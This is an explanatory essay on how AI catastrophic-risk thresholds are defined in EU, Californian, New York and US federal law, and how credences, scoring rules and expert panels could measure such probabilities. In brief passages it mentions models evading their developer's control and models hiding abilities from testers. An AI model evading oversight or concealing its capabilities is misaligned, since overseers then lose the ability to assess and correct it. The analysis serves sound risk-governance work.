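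#### An outcome that testers can reproduce

The July 2026 amendment added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. A provider whose system has another purpose still breaks the law if such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. Foreseeability depends on the evidence, and reproducibility on what the system does when someone tries again.

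Suppose testers obtain forbidden images in 40 of 1,000 attempts on Monday and in 38 of 1,000 on Tuesday. The rate of about 4% is plausibly a physical chance. It would be the same even if the provider had never tested the system and sincerely believed it was safe. According to the amendment's preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output. The provider therefore needs evidence about a chance, much as Anthropic's recommendation on weapons requires a strong argument that attackers will not become more likely to succeed. The EU's requirement is far easier to apply, because testers can try to produce the bad outcome a thousand times in an afternoon.

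### How a provider can choose its own probability

The Act leaves much of the estimating to companies that would benefit from a low estimate. A provider can avoid the high-risk rules for a system in a sensitive area by concluding that the system poses no significant risk of harm. The European Parliament's earlier draft, which Digital Policy Alert reproduces, defined "significant risk" by its severity, intensity, probability and duration, but the final Act has no such definition. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which providers pick whichever interpretation of risk suits them.

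One way to do this is to choose which event the probability describes, for example by reporting the tiny probability of harm from a single interaction instead of the much larger probability of harm over a whole year. People can overlook mild harms in the same way. One social media post may barely affect a user's mental health, but the harm from many posts can add up.

A provider can also choose between frequentist and Bayesian statistics. As Gasiola and colleagues describe the dispute, frequentists treat probability as how often something happens, so they may say that a harm absent from the data has a probability of zero. Bayesians start with a prior, a judgment made before seeing the data, so they can give a harm some probability even if it has never happened.

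Suppose people have used a model for three years without the disaster in the example threshold, which has a limit of 0.1% per year. The plain frequency is 0 out of 3, or 0%. A Bayesian who began by treating every yearly chance from 0% to 100% as equally plausible will estimate 20%. Another Bayesian, whose prior carries the same weight as a record of one disaster in 1,000 years, will estimate 1 in 1,003, or just under 0.1%. The same data therefore lead to estimates ranging from zero to 200 times the limit. The second Bayesian's estimate barely changed after three years of data, so it depends almost entirely on the prior.

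A careful frequentist would not stop at an estimate of zero. Gasiola and colleagues mention the upper confidence bound, a deliberately cautious estimate. After three years without a disaster, the 95% upper bound on the yearly chance is about 63%, because even a chance that high would produce three years without a disaster one time in twenty. This bound is far too loose to test a limit of 0.1%, but it is clearly not proof of safety. The plain frequency is more dangerous because a company can keep its estimate at zero by never looking for the harm.

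Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations. Regulators should probably do this, since it would expose much of the hacking. But a law with a numerical limit would still have to specify which estimate counts, because the estimates can fall on both sides of the limit, as the chief assessor's 0.069% and the expert panel's 0.13% do for the model with the doubtful filter.

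They also argue that the Act takes a "severity-first" approach, in which regulators consider how bad a harm could be before they consider its probability. The order can change the outcome. Suppose a regulator began by discarding every harm with a yearly probability below 1%. The regulator would discard a model's 0.5% probability of killing 1,000 people without considering the number of deaths, even though that risk is five times the example limit. A regulator who began with severity would still consider that risk.

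The severity-first interpretation fits the Act's bans and its list of high-risk uses well. It also means regulators have fewer probabilities to estimate, but these still include the hardest ones, the probabilities of rare and extreme harms such as an AI-assisted biological attack.

### The Code of Practice leaves the limit to companies

A separate part of the Act covers the most capable general-purpose models and concerns "systemic risk", roughly the danger of harm on a very large scale. Providers can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Its final text, reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), commits signatories to "specifying systemic risk acceptance criteria" and using them to decide whether to proceed with a model. The EU therefore expects these companies to set their own thresholds.

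The Code's detailed measures limit that freedom somewhat. Companies normally have to define risk levels by model capability, and may add risk estimates, so their criteria will mostly be capability thresholds. They also have to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but can do so in words instead of numbers. They must leave a safety margin for uncertainties, including how accurate similar assessments have been in the past.

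A safety margin makes most sense if the probability is a physical chance that the company might have misjudged. In the filter example, the chance of disaster is 0.01% if the filter is sound and 0.6% if it has a hidden flaw. The chief assessor thinks the filter is probably sound, so her best guess at the chance is 0.01%. A tenfold margin raises this to 0.1%, just within the limit. But her credence in the disaster is 0.069%, because it already includes the possibility of a flaw. The same margin would raise that to 0.69%, which is higher than the 0.6% chance with a flawed filter. A company that adds a margin to a credence can easily count the same uncertainty twice. It might still want some margin in case its assessors are careless or overconfident, but then it needs to say that this is what the margin is for.

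Another phrase in the Code is plainly about evidence. According to *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a copy of the safety chapter, signatories will often need state-of-the-art methods unless simpler ones are enough for systemic risk to be "conclusively ruled out". This presumably means that no serious doubt remains, since no test of a capable model could establish the literal meaning, a probability of zero. The phrase is a standard for choosing methods, so a company may release a model without meeting it.

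### "Foreseeable and material" in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's activities with a frontier model "will materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The harm must come about in one of a few ways, such as through a model helping with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

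The definition combines different ideas of likelihood. "Foreseeable" concerns what people could have anticipated from the evidence. "Will materially contribute" concerns cause and effect, and is true or false regardless of what anyone anticipated. "Material" suggests that the risk must be big enough to matter, but the statute doesn't define it. Since the definition already sets a minimum severity, "material" seems to refer mainly to probability.

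US securities law offers one way to interpret "material" in SB 53. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a case about what companies must tell investors, the Supreme Court held that whether a possible future event is material depends on both its probability and its magnitude. If courts read SB 53 the same way, a 0.1% yearly probability of 100,000 deaths could be material while the same probability of 51 deaths was not. Courts might instead give the word its everyday meaning of "not trivial".

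SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk can be vague because it does not set a limit. Developers may release a model that poses such a risk, but large developers must publish how they assess and manage these risks. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes this as trusting companies to design their own risk management while enabling government bodies to check their claims. A low bar makes sense for deciding which risks companies must write about, because a 0.01% probability of disaster may be worth addressing in a safety framework even if it is not a reason to withhold the model.

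New York's RAISE Act started out stricter. The version that legislators passed in 2025 barred developers from deploying a model if this would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", a risk threshold that used an adjective instead of a number. Legislators have since replaced that article with the text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Their statement of intent still mentions developers "taking due care" in proportion to "the scale of the foreseeable risks". But the definition of catastrophic risk now has the same "foreseeable and material" wording as California's, as Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* points out.

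The New York law does not take effect until January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that enforcement will not begin until that month. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the other two as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

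The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) also used California's phrase "foreseeable and material risk", with some exclusions. The bill's sponsor has since revised it. One exclusion, which SB 53 shares, covers information in a model's output that people could find in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". This makes the definition partly one of marginal risk, because information already available in a library, for example, doesn't count. The baseline is well chosen because it leaves out other foundation models. A developer can't excuse its model by pointing out that a competitor's model gives the same instructions, so developers can't keep raising the baseline for one another.

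### When could a government block a model?

Anthropic's draft federal bill, which became public in October 2026, uses the same definition for a more demanding purpose, deciding whether to block a model's release. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), independent evaluators who found such a risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department would then present the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would make the decision. This arrangement suits evidential probability, because the evidence would have to persuade the judge, however confident the company or the department was.

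The draft has a second condition. Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026) reports that officials would have to establish that the threat was "imminent" and that nothing else could prevent the catastrophe. "Imminent" is about timing as well as likelihood. Suppose use of a model has a 5% probability per year of killing 1,000 people, fifty times the example limit, and an attack is equally likely at any time. The probability on any given day is about 0.014%, so officials might never be able to truthfully call the disaster imminent, despite the high annual risk.

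Zvi Mowshowitz called this an "absurdly high bar", and I think that is fair for slow or steady risks. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft's language on risk thresholds came directly from California law, though he accepted that it might be time to reconsider those thresholds. But California's legislators used that definition to decide what companies must disclose, and a definition that works for disclosure may be a poor test of when the government can intervene.

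Other federal proposals rely more on officials' judgment. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security could order companies to shut down or slow models that "the government deems too dangerous", according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). If that summary is right, an official's credence might be enough for an order. By early December there were three more comprehensive proposals, all with powers to block dangerous models, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They consider a draft called the SAFE AI Act the strongest. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. "Seemed" is the journalists' word, but the drafters should decide whether a model must be dangerous or only appear so to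 the Secretary.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal that names no author, mostly avoids probability. Federal agencies would sort models into published hazard levels, each with required safeguards. The levels are modeled on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels used in laboratories. The nuclear categories depend on how much harm a release of material could do, so the AI levels might resemble capability thresholds written by the government. Someone would still have to decide which safeguards made a disaster improbable enough at each level.

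The proposal's liability provisions for military and intelligence AI concern what companies believe. Companies could face penalties if they "knowingly conceal serious risks" or "recklessly disregard warning signs". A company can only knowingly conceal a risk that it believes exists, so its actual credence would matter in court. The proposal also criticizes current legal protections because they can shield companies from liability even for risks "they should have anticipated", which is an evidential standard.

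The UK has not settled on any of these approaches. *Guardrails for growth*, a November 2026 report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, puts "Define the harms and acceptable risks" first in its list of ten gaps.

### Do "reasonable" and "foreseeable" mean evidential probability?

Lawyers use these words to hold people to what they should have known. Roughly, a harm is foreseeable if a sensible person in the developer's position would have seen it coming. Foreseeability is close to evidential probability and differs from both credence and physical chance. The chief assessor described above never read the reports in her company's files, which showed that three of ten earlier filters had the flaw. Her credence in the disaster was only 0.069%, but a court would probably call the flaw foreseeable. If instead the filter had a flaw that no test could have revealed at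 the time, the physical chance would have been 0.6% all along, and the developer could reasonably argue that nobody could have foreseen the disaster.

SB 53 contains the best textual support for this reading. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts a statement that the developer made "in good faith" and that was "reasonable under the circumstances". Good faith depends on what the developer believed, and the reasonableness requirement means that sincere belief is not enough. But the developer doesn't have to be right about the physical chance, as long as its statement was honest and well founded.

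However, foreseeability is mainly a test of which harms count, and a harm can be foreseeable but very improbable. In the English case *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a cricket ball flew out of a ground and hit a woman in the road. Players had hit balls out of the ground about six times in thirty years. The judges agreed that the accident was foreseeable but found the club not liable, because the risk was so small that a reasonable club could ignore it. The word "foreseeable" alone therefore doesn't set a probability cutoff the way the 0.1% in the example threshold does.

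The judges also relied on a frequency. A reasonable person goes by the record of past accidents when that record is good, and evidential probability is then close to physical chance. The two can differ when the record is short or missing, as it is for AI catastrophes. Competent experts then disagree about what the evidence supports, and a reasonable developer might be able to defend any of a range of estimates. In the filter example, five experts put the probability of a flaw between 5% and 50%.

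"Reasonable" often describes conduct rather than probability. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that in September 2026 senators were discussing a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Whether a step is reasonable depends partly on its cost. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a person should take a precaution if it costs less than the harm multiplied by its probability.

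This test can be stricter or looser than a risk threshold. Suppose a model has a 0.08% probability per year of killing 1,000 people, which is within the example limit, and a better filter would halve that probability for $1 million a year. The filter would prevent an expected 0.4 deaths a year, worth $4 million if we value a life at $10 million, so a reasonable developer should install it even though the model already meets the threshold. Another model might have a 0.2% probability that its developer could reduce only at enormous cost. That developer might satisfy a duty of care while exceeding the limit.

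Courts' rules about proof can make the outcome of a case depend on whether a law refers to evidential probability or physical chance. In most US civil cases, a party must show that a fact is more likely than not. Suppose a judge accepts, based on reports in the company's files, that the filter has a 30% probability of being flawed. The evidential probability of the disaster is then about 0.19% per year, which is over the 0.1% limit. But if the law limits physical chance, the judge must ask whether that chance is more likely than not above 0.1%. There is a 70% probability that the filter is sound, in which case the chance is only 0.01%, so the government would lose the case on the same evidence.

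## What if the threshold refers to an assessor's degree of belief?

If the example threshold limits an assessor's credence, whether a model meets it depends on what one person thinks. The traditional way to find that out is to ask her about bets. Suppose a ticket pays $10,000 if use of the model kills 1,000 or more people in the coming year, and nothing otherwise. If the assessor considers $10 a fair price for both buying and selling the ticket, her credence is 0.1%, exactly at the limit. If her fair price is $15, her credence is 0.15%, and the model breaches the threshold. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined probability this way, as Hájek explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

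Actual bets are a poor way to measure credences. An assessor may refuse to bet on a massacre, or name a false price because she wants the company to release the model. She may also be unable to enjoy her winnings. Hájek mentions a man in Britain who made a bet during the solar eclipse of August 1999 that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. If investigators could not find out whether the attackers had used the model, nobody could settle the bet. It is usually better to ask the assessor which price she regards as fair, without requiring her to bet.

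Most people have little feel for a probability as small as 0.1%, so it helps to compare it with something familiar. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* suggests coins and dice. The example limit is very close to the probability of ten heads in a row, which is 1 in 1,024. An interviewer can ask the assessor whether she would rather win a prize if the disaster happens or if ten coin flips all land heads. If she prefers the coins, her credence is below the limit. She might only be able to give a range, for example that the disaster is more likely than eleven heads in a row (0.05%) but less likely than eight (0.4%). That range includes the limit, so the threshold would have to specify whether to compare the limit with the top of the range or with some point inside it.

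### Coherence

An assessor's prices also have to be consistent with each other. Suppose only a biological attack or a cyberattack could cause the disaster, and never both in the same year. The assessor thinks $6 is fair for a ticket on the biological route, $6 for a ticket on the cyber route, and $9 for a ticket that covers both. A bookmaker could sell her the two separate tickets for $12 and buy the combined ticket from her for $9. If the disaster happens, she collects $10,000 on one of the separate tickets and pays out $10,000 on the combined one, so she loses $3 whether or not it happens.

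Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, anyone whose betting prices break the rules of probability can be offered one, and anyone whose prices follow the rules cannot, given some restrictions on the bets. Credences that follow the rules are called coherent. The assessor could avoid the loss by refusing to bet, but it would still be unclear whether her credences meet the threshold, because her credence in the disaster as a whole is 0.09%, which is within the limit, while her credences in the two routes add up to 0.12%, which exceeds it. Anyone who relies on her number should therefore ask for her credence in each route as well as the total.

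Coherence doesn't make a credence sensible, though. An assessor who puts the probability of the disaster at one in a billion can be just as coherent as one who puts it at 10%.

### Scoring rules that reward honesty

In 1950 Glenn Brier, who worked on weather forecasting, looked for a way to grade forecasters that they couldn't exploit by misstating their beliefs. His score is a penalty of $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster's real credence is $q$. The penalty she expects is

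$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

The last term doesn't depend on what she states, so she minimizes the expected penalty by stating $p=q$, her real credence. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call a rule strictly proper if only an honest forecast minimizes the expected penalty. Another strictly proper rule is the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

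Some natural-looking penalties are not proper. Suppose a company fined its assessors in proportion to the absolute difference between $p$ and $y$. An assessor who believed that a disaster was 1% likely would expect a fine proportional to $0.01(1 − p) + 0.99p$, or $0.01 + 0.98p$. This is smallest when $p$ is zero, so the assessor would expect a lower fine for reporting zero than for reporting 1%.

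Even a proper scoring rule gives only a weak incentive when probabilities are small. If the assessor believes 1% and states 0.1%, her expected Brier penalty rises by 0.009², or about 0.00008, on a scale where a completely wrong forecast receives a penalty of 1. If her employer stands to make billions of dollars from releasing the model, a penalty this small is unlikely to deter her from understating the risk. Scoring is more useful for an assessor who already wants to be accurate.

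### Can reasonable assessors disagree?

Philosophers disagree about how far evidence determines what a person should believe. Bayesians in de Finetti's tradition require only that people have coherent credences and revise them in the right way when they learn something. Defenders of the Uniqueness Thesis, at the other extreme, hold that any body of evidence supports exactly one rational credence. Hájek notes that most Bayesians hold a view in between.

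If the Uniqueness Thesis is true, a threshold for credences could be nearly as demanding as one for evidential probability, as long as it required the assessor to be rational and to know the relevant evidence. An assessor who stated 0.07% when the evidence supported 0.19% would be mistaken. If the thesis is false, both numbers might be reasonable, and whether the model passed would depend on which assessor the company had hired.

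The gap can be large. The two Bayesians got 20% and just under 0.1% from the same three years without a disaster, though both were coherent and updated correctly. More data would eventually bring their estimates together, but the more worried one would need 998 years without a disaster before judging that the model met the threshold.

Assessors disagree less when they know the relevant chances. The philosopher David Lewis proposed that someone who knows the chance of an event, and has no better information about the outcome, should adopt that chance as her credence. In the filter example, everyone accepts that the yearly chance of disaster is 0.01% if the filter is sound and 0.6% if it is flawed, so every reasonable credence lies between those figures. An assessor's credence exceeds the 0.1% limit if she thinks the probability of a flaw is above about 15%. The assessors therefore only need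 to agree on whether the probability is above or below 15%, which they can do by testing the filter.

A threshold that refers to credence should at least specify whose credence counts and what that person must have read. It could also require every competent assessor's credence to be below the limit, but a single pessimist could then block any model. Combining the assessors' numbers would turn the threshold into a limit on a consensus estimate.

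### When the safety argument might be wrong

A company's assessor will often start from an argument that the risk is tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such an argument only gives the probability of disaster if the argument is sound. An assessor who wants the probability of disaster itself also has to allow for a mistake. If $s$ is the probability that the argument is sound, $r$ is the risk according to the argument, and $f$ is the risk if the argument fails, then the total probability of disaster is

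$$s\,r+(1-s)\,f$$

Suppose an assessor is 95% sure of an argument that puts the yearly risk from a model at 1 in 100,000. If the argument fails, she thinks the risk is 2%. Her credence in the disaster should be

$$0.95\times 0.00001+0.05\times 0.02=0.0000095+0.001=0.0010095$$

This is about 0.101%, just over the example threshold, even though the risk estimated in the argument is a hundredth of the threshold. About 99% of the total comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Improving the calculation would barely help, because even an estimate of one in a billion would leave the total very slightly over 0.1%. But if further checking raised her confidence in the argument from 95% to 96%, the total would fall to 0.081% and the model would pass.

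She still has reason to doubt the verdict. The model passes if she is at least 95.05% sure of the argument, and nobody can tell whether they are 95% or 95.05% sure of something. Her 2% estimate of the risk after a failure is even less reliable. If she put that risk at 0.5%, her total would be about 0.026%, well within the limit, and at 10% it would be about 0.5%. Ord and colleagues admit that this term is generally the harder one to estimate.

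They suggest splitting the other term, the probability that the argument is sound, into three more manageable questions: whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model applies it properly to the case, and whether the calculations are correct. An assessor who gave these 98%, 98% and 99%, each assuming that the earlier steps were right, would be about 95% sure of the whole argument. Experts make mistakes at each step. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, American weapons designers expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Calculation errors are also common. Studies suggest that hospital staff get the dose wrong in roughly 1–2% of cases, even though a patient's life may depend on it.

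Allowing for error could raise or lower an estimate. Ord and colleagues argue that if an argument puts the risk extremely low, almost any alternative will be higher. That is right about the average, but many flaws turn out to be harmless. One of their examples is a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found that the analysis had ignored a bias. People can only observe a planet that has survived, so Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. After correcting for this, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year, lower than an earlier limit of two in a billion. The assessor's 2% therefore has to be an average over all the ways her argument could fail, including the harmless ones.

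Adding an independent argument helps much more than refining the estimate from the first one. Suppose the assessor has a second argument that, like the first, gives a risk of 1 in 100,000 and is 95% likely to be sound, but would fail for unrelated reasons. The probability that both arguments fail is then 0.25%. If the risk is 2% when both fail, the total risk falls to about 0.006%. But arguments about AI often share an assumption, such as the claim that a model can't hide its abilities from its testers. If both arguments depend on an assumption that has a 3% probability of being false, their joint failure adds at least 0.06 percentage points to the total.

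These calculations also show an advantage of the credence reading. An assessor who reports her own degree of belief has to include her doubts about the argument, whereas a company that reports only a model's result can easily leave such doubts out.

### How long would it take to catch a bad assessor?

Even if nobody can check an assessor's reasoning, people can still check her record. *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) recommends testing a forecaster by betting against her at her own odds. The more a critic wins, the stronger the evidence against her probabilities. Suppose she gives a probability of 0.1% to each of many independent events, but the true rate is 1%. A critic who bets at her odds that each event will happen would profit on average.

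A critic who suspects that the rate is 1% can bet so that his money grows tenfold whenever an event happens, because 1% is ten times 0.1%. Whenever an event doesn't happen, he keeps 0.99/0.999 of his money, or about 99.1%. By the assessor's own probabilities these bets are fair. But if the critic is right, the logarithm of his money grows on average by

$$0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.001}+0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.999}\approx 0.02303-0.00896=0.01407$$

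per forecast. To have 20-to-1 evidence against the assessor, he must multiply his money by 20, so the average number of forecasts he needs is about

$$\frac{\ln 20}{0.01407}\approx\frac{2.996}{0.01407}\approx 213$$

Twenty to one is fairly strong evidence. *Comment on Glenn Shafer's "Testing by betting"* (2020) gives a rule of thumb that a tenfold gain is roughly equivalent to a p-value of 1%, meaning that a result at least as extreme would occur only 1% of the time if the assessor were right.

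There is also a 12% probability that none of the 213 events happens, in which case the critic would lose most of his money and the record would favor the assessor by about seven to one, even though she was wrong by a factor of ten. Smaller errors take far longer to detect. If the true rate were 0.2%, double what she stated, the critic would need about 7,700 forecasts.

At one forecast a year about one model, collecting enough forecasts would take 213 years. A company could combine forecasts about many models, but they wouldn't be independent if the models shared the same safeguards. It would be much faster to test the assessor on more common events, such as whether outside testers will get past a filter within a month. If she said 10% for events that happened 30% of the time, the critic would need only about 20 forecasts to show the error. Ord and colleagues similarly recommend checking a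 method's predictions for smaller and more frequent disasters.

Such a test would probably expose a generally careless assessor, but passing it is only weak evidence of her skill at forecasting rare disasters. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), a study of forecasts about simulated worlds, cites earlier findings that good overall calibration doesn't carry over well to rare events.

Average scores can hide how well a forecaster predicts rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 questions about events that happen half the time and 50 about events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly, but is no better than chance on the others, gets an average Brier penalty of about 0.125. One who has no special knowledge of the rare events, but is moderately good at the others, gets a better score of about 0.1. A company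 that used average scores to choose someone to assess catastrophes would therefore hire the second forecaster, even though the first is better at predicting rare events.

### Are these probabilities too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not rely on such numbers at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they argue that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a skeptic. The forecaster can count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing in history resembles human extinction caused by AI. The forecaster can calculate the probability from a theory, as astronomers do for asteroids, but there is no comparable theory of technological progress and politics. That leaves the forecaster's own judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as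 a guess.

Their best evidence is that the guesses differ widely. In a months-long tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster, someone with a strong forecasting record on other questions, put it at 0.38%. The top quarter of the AI experts gave at least 12%, and the bottom quarter of the superforecasters gave almost zero. The participants tried to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

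Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that you can't tell from a track record which forecasters exaggerate rare risks. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1%. They calculate that telling the two apart would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

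Those figures make the problem look worse than it is. The two imaginary forecasters are answering different questions, and only about one question in a hundred concerns an event less likely than 1%. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) point out in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that scores are directly comparable only when forecasters have faced exactly the same situations. If two forecasters instead considered the same 300 independent events, one might give each event a probability of 1% and the other one in a million. If none of the events happened, that outcome would be about 20 times as likely under the lower estimate, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. A record could therefore reveal exaggeration in principle, but there is no set of 300 independent AI catastrophes to forecast, so Narayanan and Kapoor are still right that a record can't settle this dispute.

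Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weaker against the example threshold than against forecasts of extinction, because attacks and accidents have killed 1,000 people before, and analysts can test some of the steps that would lead to an AI-assisted attack. They also accept that forecasts may help companies make their own decisions. They object to governments restricting people's freedom on the basis of numbers that reasonable people could reject. So a company could still use a credence threshold for its own decisions, but a law that used one would need a better justification than one assessor's credence.

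A possible compromise is to keep the probability but ask for more information with it. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) recommends also asking how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one, with the remainder counted as ignorance. For example, one assessor might assign 0.1% to evidence for a catastrophe and 99.9% to evidence against it. Another might assign 0.001% and 0.999%, leaving 99% for ignorance. Lohn calculates probability from the ratio of the evidence for and against, so both assessors have a probability of 0.1%, and the example threshold would treat them alike. A regulator should worry more about the second case. However, Lohn concedes that experts may find these extra numbers just as hard to estimate. A rule that capped the total of ignorance and evidence for a catastrophe at 0.1% would also block almost any new model.

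#### Acting on rough numbers

The philosopher Huw Price thinks people often have to act on rough probabilities because they can't avoid making a choice. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000 per launch, but the physicist Richard Feynman found that engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Like people assessing AI risk, the engineers had no large set of past cases to count.

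Their rough estimate turned out to be much more accurate. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, or about one loss per 68 missions. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000, the probability of losing two or more would have been about one in a million. A guess based on knowledge of the hardware was therefore useful, but it would not have been precise enough to show whether the shuttle met a limit of 1 in 80. An AI assessor has the same problem if her range runs from 0.05% to 0.4%.

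Price is right that refusing to estimate a risk doesn't avoid the decision. A government that allows a release without an estimate has in effect treated the risk as acceptable. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made a related objection, asking how they can be confident that restricting AI development would increase the risk if the probabilities are so uncertain. The reader agreed that policies should be helpful even if the risk is negligible, but added that they should also be helpful if it is high.

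Much of the disagreement is about who should bear the burden of proof. Price puts the heavier burden on people who dismiss a possible catastrophe, because wrongly ignoring it would do so much harm. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on people who want to restrict AI, because governments owe citizens a justification for limiting their freedom. More accurate forecasts would not settle that question. The answer matters most when reasonable credences fall on both sides of the threshold. If they all fall on the same side, rough estimates are good enough.

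#### The comparison with company prices

Katja Grace, who writes the blog worldspiritsockpuppet, points out that businesses already put numbers on events that can't be repeated. A particular company can't go bankrupt often enough for anyone to measure its failure rate, so investors guess how likely it is to fail. Their guesses affect its share price, which other people use to make serious decisions. Grace asks how society could make subjective judgments about AI admissible in a similar way.

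This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a probability must be a measured frequency before an institution can use it, but a weaker defense of relying on one assessor. A reader of the blog objected that traders lose money when they are wrong, unlike most AI researchers who give probabilities of doom. Investors can also learn from thousands of other companies, some of which fail every year, even if the one they are pricing never has, while an assessor of AI catastrophes has no similar set of failures to learn from.

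People would survive the example disaster and could collect their winnings, so traders could in principle put a price on it. But the price would not reflect only their degrees of belief. People often pay more for insurance than they expect to get back, so a contract that pays $10,000 after the disaster might sell for $15 even if every trader thought the probability was 0.1%. A regulator who treated that price as a probability of 0.15% would conclude that the model had breached the threshold.

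## What if it refers to a consensus of experts?

If the example threshold refers to a consensus estimate, the result depends on who is on the panel and what "consensus" means, rather than on which assessor the company hired. Suppose five experts put the yearly probability that use of a model kills 1,000 or more people at 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.05%, 0.5% and 5%. They could talk until they all accept one number. An analyst could instead combine their original estimates with a pooling rule, a formula such as the mean or median. Or a team could describe the spread and conclude that informed people can defend anything from 0.001% to 5%. People call all three results a consensus, but a pooling rule doesn't require the experts to agree, and a description of the spread doesn't provide a single number to compare with 0.1%.

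*Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), a report on earthquake risk, ranks several kinds of expert agreement by how hard they are to reach. The hardest is for every expert to accept the same number. It is easier for them to accept the same probability distribution, which gives a probability for each possible value. They may more readily agree that a distribution fairly represents the views of their group, and most readily that it fairly represents the views of all specialists in their field. An expert can agree to the last of these while thinking that most of the field is wrong.

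### Delphi, Cooke's model and SSHAC

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to stop the most senior or talkative person from dominating a panel. Each expert answers privately and gives reasons. A facilitator then sends everyone an anonymous summary, usually with the median answer, the range of the middle half, and the arguments for high and low answers. The experts revise their answers, and the facilitator repeats the process until the answers stop changing much. If the answers still differ, the facilitator usually takes the median, so Delphi often needs a pooling rule too.

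A Delphi estimate represents what the group thinks after hearing everyone's reasons, but the method doesn't test whether the group is right. If the expert who said 5% drops to 0.1%, she may have heard a good argument, or she may have felt uncomfortable being at 100 times the median. Recording why she changed her estimate helps show which happened. Meyer and Booker (1990) count the thinking behind an answer as part of an expert's judgment in *Eliciting and Analyzing Expert Judgment*.

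Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, preferred to test experts and weight them by their results. Goossens and Cooke, in *Expert judgement*, warn that giving everyone's views equal representation might achieve only "a form of political consensus". In Cooke's model, experts estimate the quantities of interest and some test quantities whose true values only the analyst knows. For each quantity, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. She should think that the truth has a 5% probability of being below the low value, a 5% probability of being above the high value, and an even chance of being on either side of the middle one.

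These three values create four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. If $p_i$ are those expected shares, $s_i$ are the actual shares and $N$ is the number of test questions, the analyst calculates

$$D=2N\sum_{i=1}^{4}s_i\ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

The expert's accuracy score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a $D$ at least this large by chance. Suppose a careful expert answers ten test questions, and the four intervals contain one, four, four and one of the true answers. Her $D$ is 0.89 and her score is 0.83. An overconfident colleague's ranges are too narrow, so his intervals contain three, two, two and three. His $D$ is 15.0 and his score is 0.0018.

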